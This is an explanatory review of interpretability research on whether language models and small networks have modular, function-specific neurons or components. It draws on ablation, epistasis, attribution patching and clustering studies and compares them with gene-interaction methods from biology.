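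All the models have gated feed-forward blocks, a kind of MLP that multiplies pairs of hidden values together. A final weight matrix then combines the products, and each of its rows produces one number for the residual stream. Some rows produce far larger numbers than others in the same layer. For most models, the researchers ran one input through the network, recorded each row's largest absolute output and divided it by the layer's median. They called a row "high-gain" if this ratio was at least 5. The highest ratio in Llama-7B was about 3,959.

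They fixed one high-gain row per model before measuring any damage. They then either halved the row's weights or set them all to zero, and recorded the percentage change in loss. For comparison, they did the same with five random rows from the same layer and with the layer's five largest other rows. To measure size, they combined each row with the weights that feed it into a single matrix:

U_k = Σ_i d_ki g_i u_iᵀ

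Here d_ki is the weight that row k gives to hidden unit i, and g_i and u_i are the two sets of weights whose results the block multiplies. A row's size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of U_k. The researchers also measured how far U_k is dominated by a single direction:

q₁ = σ₁²/Σ_j σ_j²

The σ_j are the singular values of U_k, which give its strength in different directions, and σ₁ is the largest. A q₁ of 1 means all its strength lies in one direction.

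Zeroing the high-gain row did more damage than zeroing the median random row in 20 of the 22 models, and more than zeroing the median large row in 19. So looking for extreme activations helps find important rows. But the effects ranged from a 0.79% fall in loss to a 699% rise, and the median advantage over the random rows was only 0.88 percentage points.

Neither structural measure reliably predicted the damage. Across the 22 models, the change in loss had a rank correlation of 0.07 with q₁ and 0.44 with the row's size relative to its layer. The correlation with size is barely significant even before correcting for testing several measures, and it was −0.04 among the ten text models that predict the next token, where the comparison is fairest. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but knocking out the other large rows did almost no harm, which also suggests that size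 alone matters little.

Extreme activations predicted damage better within a single layer. Tzanakakis and colleagues tested 36 rows in one layer of a DNA model and 36 in one layer of the language model SmolLM2-1.7B. Among rows with a ratio of at least 5, a higher ratio usually meant more damage, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.98. Yet in SmolLM2, the row with the fourth-highest ratio did 130 times as much damage as the row with the second-highest. The researchers decided to analyse rows above and below the threshold separately only after seeing the data, so this result needs to be tested on new data.

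Setting a row to zero is a form of zero ablation, so the concerns about abnormal values apply here. In five models, the extreme activation was the same for every input tested, so mean ablation with a separate mean for each text position would have left it unchanged and probably caused little damage.

### Pairs of rows in neural networks

The study also found a close counterpart of synthetic lethality in DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden pieces of DNA sequences. Removing row 264 in layer 9 raised the loss by 0.0218, and removing row 294 in the same layer raised it by 0.0064. If the rows were independent, removing both would raise the loss by 0.0282. It actually rose by 2.0400, so

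E = 2.0400 − 0.0218 − 0.0064 = +2.0118

The typical probability given to the correct piece should have fallen to 97% of its original value, but it fell to 13%. Both rows would have seemed unimportant from single ablations alone.

When the researchers only halved the two rows, E was +0.0528. The interaction therefore occurs under milder damage, but most of it appears only when both rows are removed completely. This could mean that a backup still works at half strength, or that the network breaks down once an input is too abnormal. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can cause this second kind of failure.

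The SmolLM2 results were stranger. In one layer, removing row 227 raised the loss by 698.9%, row 161 by 287.2% and row 749 by only 2.2%. The table gives the effects of removing them in pairs.

| Rows removed | Sum of single effects | Observed effect | Epistasis (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | +986.1% | +866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | +701.1% | +772.9% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | +289.4% | +2.1% | −287.3 |

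Removing row 161 alone severely damages the model, but removing row 749 as well almost completely repairs it. Geneticists call this pattern suppression, in which a second mutation cancels the harm done by the first. A programming error could produce the same numbers by accidentally restoring a row, so the researchers repeated the measurements with separately written code and got identical results. They do not know how removing the second row repairs the model.

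These results show that two rows in the same layer don't always back each other up or do the same job. The results don't show that any of the rows form a module. Showing that would require profiles of each row's interactions with many other parts, as in yeast, but Tzanakakis and colleagues tested only a few rows per model.

### Compensation after ablation

A single ablation in a language model can also do less damage than expected because other components compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) studied this in a model recalling facts. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another increased its effect on the output. This surprised them because a model never loses a layer in normal use, so capacity reserved for that would be wasted.

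*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same phenomenon for single attention heads. It compared each head's direct effect on the output with the change in output after resample ablation of that head. If a head directly adds 2 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.5. For many heads in later layers, the model replaced part, but not all, of the lost effect.

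Part of the explanation is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before later components read it. When one head's output is missing, LayerNorm can amplify what remains, even if no component serves as a backup.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) offers another explanation: some apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the correct token's score and a later head subtracts a third of whatever the first head adds, for a total of 2. Ablating the first head removes both its contribution of 3 and the opposing 1, so the score falls by only 2. This looks like repair, even though the second head follows the same rule as before.

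The sign of the interaction in a double ablation does not distinguish a counterweight from a backup, because in both cases the score falls by more than the single ablations predict. Suppose ablating the first head alone lowers the score by 2 and ablating its counterweight alone raises it by 1. The predicted combined fall is 1, but ablating both heads lowers the score by 2. Now suppose the second head is instead a backup that adds 2 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the score by 1 and ablating the backup does nothing, so the predicted fall is again 1, but ablating both lowers the score by 3. Ablating the second head alone distinguishes the two cases, since this raises the score if the head is a counterweight and has no effect if it is an idle backup.

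*Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested its idea on a well-known circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". All seven heads that followed its proportional rule were counterweights. Compensation may not always work this way, and earlier studies of the same circuit found backup heads that become active when the main ones are missing. But a positive E alone does not establish redundancy.

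### Too many pairs to test

A network with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, few enough to test. Its roughly 37,000 MLP neurons make about 680 million pairs, and testing each pair requires running the model on enough text to measure the loss.

Testing a random sample of pairs works badly if interactions are rare. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019) simulated the removal of every pair and every triplet among 279 of the worm's neurons and used the wiring diagram to calculate how many muscles the remaining neurons could control independently. Only 57 of the 38,781 pairs reduced control when both neurons were removed but not when either was removed alone. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain one or two of these on average. Only 46 of the 3,580,779 triplets caused a loss that no smaller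 combination explained. These are predictions from wiring, and real worms may have more interactions or fewer.

Another option is to test only the pairs that seem promising. In *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells*, Lin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) used principles from the yeast networks to choose modules of human genes, then tested all pairs within them in eight cancer cell lines. This is sensible for finding drug targets but less useful for discovering modules, because researchers who test only within presumed modules cannot tell whether interactions are less common between modules.

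Boldhaus and colleagues tried to predict synthetic lethal pairs from wiring alone in simulated networks of 20 genes. The best simple predictor was the number of targets two genes shared. Its accuracy ranged from 0.63 to 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was highest in sparse networks. By itself, this number is no use in an unpruned MLP, because all neurons in a layer have the same targets.

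Researchers can also reduce n by ablating whole groups of neurons, as some have done with the neurons that matter most for a particular kind of task. Ten groups give only 45 pairs, but this method can't detect interactions within a group.

Tzanakakis and colleagues tried a statistical approach on ten high-gain rows in DNABERT-2. They removed various combinations of rows and fitted the formula

increase in loss ≈ Σ_i b_i z_i + Σ_{i<j} c_ij z_i z_j

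Here z_i is 1 if row i is missing and 0 otherwise, b_i is the fitted effect of removing row i, and c_ij is the fitted interaction between rows i and j. They fitted the model on 78 combinations, used 20 more to tune it, and tested it on another 20. The model explained 79% of the variation in the test combinations, compared with 58% for a version without interactions. The largest of the 45 fitted interactions was between rows 264 and 294, although the fit did not include the experiment that removed only those two rows.

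This is good evidence that pairwise interactions matter in that model and help predict the effects of larger combinations. But the method did not save work in finding the interactions, since testing all 45 pairs directly would have taken fewer runs than the 118 combinations measured. With thousands of neurons, a method like this would save work only if most interactions were close to zero and the fitting procedure took advantage of that.

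## Do language models use separate neurons for separate kinds of task?

Large language models use separate neurons for separate kinds of task to some extent. The neurons most important for grammar are largely different from those most important for arithmetic, and disrupting one set does little harm to the other ability. But the separation weakens when researchers include less important neurons, and studies that divide a model into larger parts find little of it. These studies' methods closely resemble those biologists use to find groups of genes with a shared function.

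### Genes that are active together

Knockouts require a separate experiment for every gene or pair of genes. Co-expression analysis takes less work because researchers can measure thousands of genes at once. They look for genes whose activity rises and falls together across many conditions, as Bajpe and colleagues did in *E. coli*. This can reveal shared functions because genes with different roles in one pathway often have similar activity, as *Construction, Visualisation, and Clustering of Transcription Networks from Microarray Expression Data* notes.

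*Comparative transcriptomics in Yersinia pestis* applied this method to the plague bacterium and found four clusters, associated with making ribosomes (the cell's protein factories), taking up iron, sulfur metabolism and energy metabolism. If a gene of unknown function falls in the iron cluster, it may well help the cell take up iron. *Clustering Algorithms*, a review, calls this reasoning "guilt by association". Other evidence then has to confirm the suggested function.

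Biologists also test whether a whole cluster shares a function. Zeeberg, Reinhold and colleagues (2012), in *Functional Categories Associated with Clusters of Genes That Are Co-Expressed*, clustered genes by their activity across 60 human cancer cell lines. They then looked up each cluster's genes in the Gene Ontology, a database that assigns genes to biological processes. An enrichment test of this kind compares the number of genes from one category in a cluster with the number in a random set of the same size. If N genes include K from the category, the probability that a random set of n genes contains exactly k of them is

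P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 100 of a bacterium's 4,000 genes handle iron. A random set of 40 genes would contain one of them on average, and would have less than a one in ten million chance of containing ten or more. A cluster with ten is therefore enriched for iron genes. Researchers usually test many clusters against thousands of categories, so they have to correct for the number of tests.

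### Neurons that are active together

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a close counterpart of co-expression analysis in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*. They ran varied texts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded how active each neuron was on each text, relative to its usual level. They then divided the neurons and texts simultaneously into K modules, each containing a set of neurons and the texts on which those neurons are most active.

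Their method searches for the division with the highest value of ξ × B. The first factor, ξ, is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second favours modules of similar size:

B = K / Σ_k 1/(|U_k| |S_k|)

Here |U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of neurons and texts in module k. With 100 neurons and 100 texts, two modules of 50 neurons and 50 texts each give B = 2,500. If one module has 90 of each and the other has 10 of each, B is about 198. Without this factor, the search tends to produce one huge module and several tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest score, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

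The resulting modules are easy to name. With ten modules in the 3-billion-parameter model, one covered algorithmic programming. With 20, there were separate modules for analysing code and for software and systems. In the largest model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of ten modules identified a text's category 75% of the time. With the best of five standard clustering methods, the figure was 73%, so most of this accuracy doesn't depend on the new method.

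These results do not show that the model uses separate neurons for separate functions. For simplicity, Yu and colleagues assign every neuron to exactly one module, so the modules could not overlap even if most neurons served several functions. A search for the best division would also find some structure in random numbers, as with the modularity score Q. The main experiments do not include an untrained model or ablations, and a neuron can be active during a task without affecting the answer.

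### How attribution patching works

Attribution patching estimates how much each neuron affects an answer. It uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is".

The researcher runs both prompts and records every neuron's activation, z. The next step is to calculate m, the score that the model gives to "are" minus the score it gives to "is", and the gradient of m, which is how fast m changes with each neuron's activation. A neuron's attribution is

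attribution_i = (z_i^original − z_i^alternative) × ∂m/∂z_i

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the plural prompt and 1 on the singular one, and raising its activation by 1 raises m by 0.2. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so setting its activation to 1 during the plural prompt should lower m by about 0.4. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals but has no influence on the verb gets an attribution of zero.

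The main advantage of attribution patching is speed. It needs only the two runs and one gradient calculation per pair, whereas replacing activations one at a time would take a separate run for each of a large model's millions of neurons. However, it assumes that every effect is linear. If a neuron's effect has levelled off at its current activation, the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the activation could change the answer.

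Minimal pairs also limit which neurons the method can find. A neuron that is essential for arithmetic gets an attribution of zero if its activation is the same for "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". The method finds neurons that help the model tell the two prompts apart, which may be a small part of what the task requires, so it will tend to miss neurons that many tasks share.

### Forty-six tasks in six large models

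The largest study of this kind is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network of regions in the human brain, although many of the tasks have not been tested on people's brains. The physical tasks include predicting whether an object will float or sink, and the social ones include inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

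For each task, they summed each neuron's attributions over all the minimal pairs that the model answered correctly and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They considered only neurons inside the MLPs at the last position before the answer. They measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

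The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Across the six models, same-domain overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high as different-domain overlap. An algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap, without using the domain labels, and the groups largely matched the domains. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.78.

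A Jaccard index of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain share about 23% of their top neurons, so most of a task's top neurons are not common to the whole domain. Tasks from different domains share only about 6%, but this is still far more than the 0.1% that two random sets of this size would share.

Han and colleagues then used ablation to test the effects of the top neurons for one task on the model's performance on another. While the model worked on the second task, they replaced those neurons' activations with the ones they would have had on the alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

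| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The evidence is clearest for language. Disrupting language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and disrupting reasoning neurons hardly affected language, which is a double dissociation. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy drops was not statistically significant. The overall averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain drop would be about 19 points.

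The size of the drop also depends on the type of ablation. Activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried mean ablation, which removes information without adding false information. The drop shrank from 14.9 points to 1.8 within the physical domain and from 19.6 to 6.2 within the language domain. Drops in other domains were about 0.6 points. The drops were therefore still larger within a domain than in other domains, but the model can mostly do the tasks without the information these neurons usually carry. Other neurons probably carry some of the same information.

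### Is it the wording of the tasks?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words. Physical tasks often mention objects and materials, while social tasks often mention people and feelings. A model could therefore use overlapping neurons for tasks in the same domain only because the prompts share words.

Han and colleagues tested whether similar prompts could explain why tasks from the same domain share neurons. They first grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons. The best of four similarity measures, which represents the meaning of whole sentences, recovered the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the value for neurons. Tasks from the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted, with all four measures. But the remaining effect of domain was much smaller with the sentence measure (0.14) than with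 the other three (0.38 to 0.47), so similar meaning may explain a good part of the overlap.

The analysis also covered GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks but fails the others, usually because it ranks the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. Its clearest division was between the language tasks and all the others, whereas it should have had the same four groups as the large models if wording alone produced the overlap. Overlap was still 2.67 times as high within domains as between them, but the ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks.

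This is useful but imperfect evidence that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on being able to reason. When the researchers left out the formal tasks instead, GPT-2's ratio rose to 4.10, close to the average for the large models, although the difference was still small relative to the variation between pairs of tasks. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size and training, so its lack of reasoning ability might not be the only reason its results differ.

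Neither control fully accounts for the form of the answers. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, with numbers as answers, and attribution patching is applied at the position just before the answer. All nine tasks could share neurons that help choose between numbers, even if they used different neurons for the calculations.

### Overlap before any training

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) used the same method to follow a small model, Pythia-410M, from the start of its training. Eight of their 14 tasks were in language, four in physical reasoning and two in social reasoning. For each task, they kept the top 1% (983) of the model's 98,304 neurons.

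Two grammar tasks shared 15.3% of their neurons, or about 150, before training, when the weights were still random. Both test whether a noun agrees in number with the word before it, one with regular nouns ("that boy", "those boys") and the other with irregular ones ("that axis", "those axes"). As a baseline, Li and Li paired each of these tasks with a third one that puts an adjective before the noun ("this bad dish", "these bad dishes"). After one training step, those pairs shared an average of 4.2% of their neurons, so the overlap between the regular and irregular tasks was about 3.6 times the baseline.

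The prompts may explain this. In the regular and irregular tasks, the last word before the answer is the one that changes, for example from "that" to "those". The first MLP in Pythia receives only the current word, so any of its neurons that respond differently to these two words will do so in both tasks. In the adjective task, the last word is an adjective that is the same in both prompts, so neurons in the first layer respond to it identically, and all of them did have an attribution of exactly zero.

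But this explanation does not fit another of Li and Li's experiments. When they inserted a random word between "that" or "those" and the noun, about 410 of the 983 top neurons were still in the first layer, so they leave the cause open.

Training then greatly increased the overlap, which jumped around steps 19 and 80 and reached about 54% by step 85. The physical tasks, on which the model made little progress, shared hardly any more neurons with one another than with tasks from other domains. Li and Li suggest that overlap rises above the baseline only in domains the model is learning. This agrees with the GPT-2 comparison but rests on two training runs of one small model.

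The Pythia result shows that similar prompts can produce overlap in a network that cannot do either task. Some of the overlap within domains in the large models could have the same cause. The result does not refute the study of those models, because it concerns one pair of almost identical tasks and none of the 14 tasks involves formal reasoning. The 15.3% is also not comparable with the 12.9% from the large models. It is the share of one set that also belongs to the other, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 8.3%, and it comes from the top 1% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%.

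### Why the controls should include an untrained network

Other interpretability methods have a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several that find plausible explanations even in neural networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of spots they tested.

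One of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It automatically scored how well a description of each feature predicted when the feature was active. The scores were similar for trained models and models with randomised weights, and were close to chance only when random inputs replaced the words. Text is highly structured, and even a random network preserves some of that structure.

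Han and colleagues randomly reassigned tasks to domains 10,000 times and found that overlap within the real domains was far higher than within the shuffled ones. The grouping is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but similar prompts could produce the same result without any training. An untrained network can test that possibility, which shuffling labels cannot do. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, uses models with random weights to find out what training adds beyond the architecture and the way the model splits text into tokens.

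Han and colleagues did not include a randomised model for comparison. Running attribution patching on randomised copies of their six models would show how much of the 12.9% overlap comes from the prompts and the architecture. This comparison would be less useful for the ablation results, because an untrained model can't do the tasks even before ablation. The selective drops in accuracy are therefore better evidence of learned specialisation than the overlap is.

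*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only part of a network, or using a partly trained one. These are harder tests, since a partly trained model may already encode a lot of information about words. If such a model had the same four groups before it could solve the reasoning tasks, the groups would probably reflect vocabulary more than reasoning.

### Larger parts, less separation

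Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits instead of sets of neurons. They treated each attention head and each whole MLP as a node. To score the edges between nodes, they used a more accurate version of attribution patching that averages the gradient at several points between the original and alternative prompts instead of using just one. For each task, they kept just enough of the highest-scoring edges to recover 85% of the model's performance when they gave all the other edges their values from the alternative prompt.

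The study covered ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested grammar and word meaning, such as the agreement of subject and verb. The other five tested reasoning or recall, such as naming the capital of a country. The median overlap between circuits, again measured by the Jaccard index, was 0.15 for pairs of tasks within the grammar and word-meaning group and 0.11 for pairs from different groups. Nearly all the overlaps were higher than chance, by the same formula biologists use for enrichment, but there was no sign of a single circuit for language.

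Hanna and colleagues got a different answer when they ran each task using only the circuit for another task. Circuits for grammar and word meaning did better on other tasks of that kind than on reasoning and recall, and circuits for reasoning and recall also did better on their own kind of task. Circuits with few edges in common can therefore still be partly interchangeable. One possible reason is that overlap counts every edge equally, while performance may depend mostly on a few strong ones.

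Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used larger parts still. Their units were whole weight matrices, seven in each layer, in three related models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They began with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked ChatGPT which of 53 cognitive skills each question required. They then pruned the models separately for each question set and recorded how much of each matrix survived. Combining the two sets of results gave every skill a strength of connection to every matrix:

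strength(skill, matrix) = Σ_datasets (questions needing the skill) × (importance of the matrix)

The importance of a matrix is the share of its weights that survived pruning, scaled down if pruning changed the model's accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues built one network linking skills that relied on the same matrices and another linking matrices that served the same skills. They then searched both for communities with the Louvain method. For the matrices, they combined the results of 100 runs, which reduces the problem of different divisions scoring almost equally well.

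The communities of skills matched the usual categories of memory, executive function, language and social cognition about as well as expected by chance (adjusted Rand index between −0.05 and 0.08). The communities of matrices differed in the mix of skills they served, but none specialised in one category.

The researchers also tested whether the communities were useful for fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular kind of data. They compared updating only the matrices in the community that best matched the data, updating an equal number of other matrices chosen at random, and updating all the matrices. Updating all of them gave the highest accuracy. The matrices in the matching community changed the most during training, but updating them gave no higher accuracy than updating the randomly chosen ones.

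This is weaker evidence against specialisation than it seems. Each "random" matrix was of the same type as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away, so it may have had a similar function. The tests also used only 100 questions, which is too few to detect a difference of a few percentage points. The communities of skills depend partly on ChatGPT's labels. If ChatGPT nearly always assigns planning and problem-solving to the same questions, those two skills will have similar connections to the matrices whatever the model being studied does.

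### Localised or distributed?

Much of the disagreement comes from studies dividing the network into different parts. In the large models that Han and colleagues studied, the top neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, but were mostly different neurons within those layers. A study of whole matrices cannot detect this difference. If grammar depends on 30 neurons in a layer and arithmetic on another 30, both tasks depend on the same matrices, and the layer looks general-purpose. The circuits of Hanna and colleagues have the same limitation because each MLP is a single node. A skill can therefore depend on a specific set of neurons that are spread across layers.

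The threshold matters almost as much. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected between two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Expected for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
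| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

With the top 5% of neurons, tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as tasks from the same domain. Large sets share some members by chance, but most of the 10.2% overlap is beyond chance. Ablations in Qwen2.5-32B gave a similar result. Ablating the top 0.05% of neurons reduced accuracy about 13 times as much within domains as in other domains. Ablating the top 5% reduced it only 2.6 times as much, by 43.0 points against 16.6. The models seem to have a small number of specialised neurons and a much larger number that contribute to many tasks, so the stricter a study's threshold, the more it will emphasise the specialised neurons.

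The comparison with random sets is also lenient, because the top neurons are concentrated in certain layers, and random sets drawn from those same layers would overlap more than the table suggests. Hanna and colleagues likewise warn that the significance of an overlap depends on how one models a random circuit. They did not use a fixed percentage of edges, so their circuits vary in size, from an average of 0.71% of the model's edges for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a task about the colours of objects. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger, their Jaccard index would be only about 0.24.

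The studies also define kinds of task differently. Hanna and colleagues put reasoning about numbers, knowing capitals and tracking objects in one group. If these abilities use separate parts of the model, as the study of 46 tasks suggests, there is no reason to expect much overlap between the parts used for tasks in that group.

This cannot explain the low overlap between their grammar and word-meaning tasks. The eight language tasks in the larger study are similar to those five, but include three versions of agreement between a noun and the word before it. Pairing these versions with each other gives three of the 28 pairs of language tasks. If each of the three pairs had an overlap of 50%, together they would account for more than half of the 9.9% average. Repeating the analysis with only one version would show whether large models have neurons for language in general, or mainly neurons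 for particular rules of grammar.

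## Does modular wiring imply separate functions?

Modular wiring does not guarantee separate functions. In small test networks, two groups of neurons can have nine times as many connections within them as between them and still both process the same information. Groups can also behave quite differently in a network whose weights show almost no division. One reason for these mismatches is that the size of a weight is a poor guide to how much one part of a network affects another. Attempts to measure communication between parts directly have also run into problems.

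### Two modules with adjustable connections

Béna and Goodman (2025) tested the link directly in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* by building networks with known modules and varying the number of connections between them. Each network had two recurrent modules, each with 25 fully interconnected neurons. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one module's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other module's digit otherwise. The modules could therefore solve the task by each recognising only its own digit and sending the other a single bit for whether that digit was odd or even.

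Between the modules, a fraction p of the 625 possible connections existed in each direction. The share of all connections that lie inside modules is then 1/(1 + p), and random wiring would put half of them there, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when p is 1. It approaches 0.5, the maximum for two equal modules, as p approaches 0.

Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. For probing, they froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one module's activity. For ablation, they trained a classifier on both modules together, then masked one module and recorded how much worse it identified each digit. For correlation, they held one digit fixed, varied the other and checked how similar a module's activity remained.

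They rescaled each result so that 0 meant chance and 1 meant perfect. For probing, chance is 10%, so an accuracy of 95% becomes (0.95 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.94, and an accuracy of 50% becomes 0.44. If a module scores 0.94 on its own digit and 0.44 on the other, its specialisation is the difference, 0.5. If the two modules specialise in opposite digits, the network's score is the average of their specialisations.

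Specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, which is 80% of its maximum. At a Q of 0.4, there are about 69 connections between the modules in each direction, compared with 625 inside each module. All three measures rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, had found similar thresholds with modules of 100 neurons. Two of the three measures in that study began to rise only once Q exceeded 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the modules existed. The third, based on where the most useful 5% of weights for each digit lay, rose earlier but stayed low until Q was about 0.4.

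A likely explanation is that Q counts connections, whereas independence depends on how much information those connections can carry. Identifying one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits. A few dozen connections, each passing a continuous value at every time step, can easily carry that much.

The three measures in the 2025 study show what information a module's activity contains, which may be more than the network uses. A module can seem unspecialised because it holds information about the other digit that the network does not use. In the 2021 study, a retrained output layer could identify digits very accurately even from random, untrained modules. Béna and Goodman therefore passed each module's output through only five neurons before probing it.

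### What made the modules specialise

Modules specialised more when resources were scarce. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules. It depended mainly on the number of neurons when both modules received both digits, and in that case they specialised only if each was too small to identify both digits alone.

Specialisation also depended on the inputs. It disappeared as Béna and Goodman made the two digits more likely to match, because knowing one digit then revealed a lot about the other. It was stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set of letters.

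Specialisation was also higher when both modules fed one output layer. With separate output layers, the network took its answer from the more confident one, and often the same module supplied every answer. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored as unspecialised. Béna and Goodman point out that the modules are arguably still dividing the labour if one produces the answer and the other supplies context, but their measures do not detect this.

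Specialisation could also change within a single run. With unchanging images, it fell as soon as highly connected modules began to communicate, then stayed level. With noisy images, which provided new information at every step, it kept falling. In a third experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules specialised in it. Once the second digit appeared, each module specialised in its own digit before the specialisation faded again. The wiring stayed the same throughout, so no score calculated from it could show these changes.

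### Grouping neurons by response or by effect

Before looking for functional modules, researchers have to decide when two neurons have the same function. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared two kinds of answer. By an "upstream" measure, neurons are similar if they respond to the same inputs. By a "downstream" measure, they are similar if changing them has the same effect on the output. One measure of each kind is

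upstream(i, j) = |Σ_k (h_ik − h̄_i)(h_jk − h̄_j)|/(K − 1)

downstream(i, j) = |average over inputs of Σ_o (∂y_o/∂h_i)(∂y_o/∂h_j)|

Here h_ik is the activation of neuron i on input k, h̄_i is its average over all K inputs, and ∂y_o/∂h_i is how fast output o changes with neuron i's activation. The table shows three made-up neurons in a network that recognises cats and dogs.

| Neuron | Activation on four images | Effect on the "cat" output | Effect on the "dog" output |
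|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |

Neurons A and B have an upstream similarity of 1.33 and a downstream similarity of 0. For A and C, the values are 0 and 9. The upstream measure therefore groups A with B, and the downstream measure groups A with C.

Lange and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in 249 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used two upstream and two downstream measures, each with and without a correction for scale. For every measure, they treated the similarities between neurons as edges and searched for the division with the highest Q. The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. The corrected measures disagreed too, so rescaling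 of neurons cannot explain the difference.

The same split appeared in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly, so it comes mostly from the measures and the architecture, not from what the networks learned. Digit recognition may also have no natural sub-tasks, in which case there would be no true modules for the measures to agree on. A network trained on a task with clear sub-tasks would be a better test.

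There is a theoretical reason to expect disagreement even then. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes networks in which each neuron responds to its own mixture of two inputs. The mixtures vary without falling into distinct types, so the responses form no clusters. Separate groups of neurons can still pass different inputs to the output, depending on how each neuron's incoming weights relate to its outgoing weights.

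The study by Lange and colleagues also helps explain why dropout unexpectedly made weights more clustered in the networks of Filan and colleagues. Dropout increased Q more than penalties on large weights did, but the number of clusters hardly changed. The neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, probably so that one could replace another that dropout had switched off. A high Q can therefore be a sign of redundancy and only weak evidence that the clusters do different jobs.

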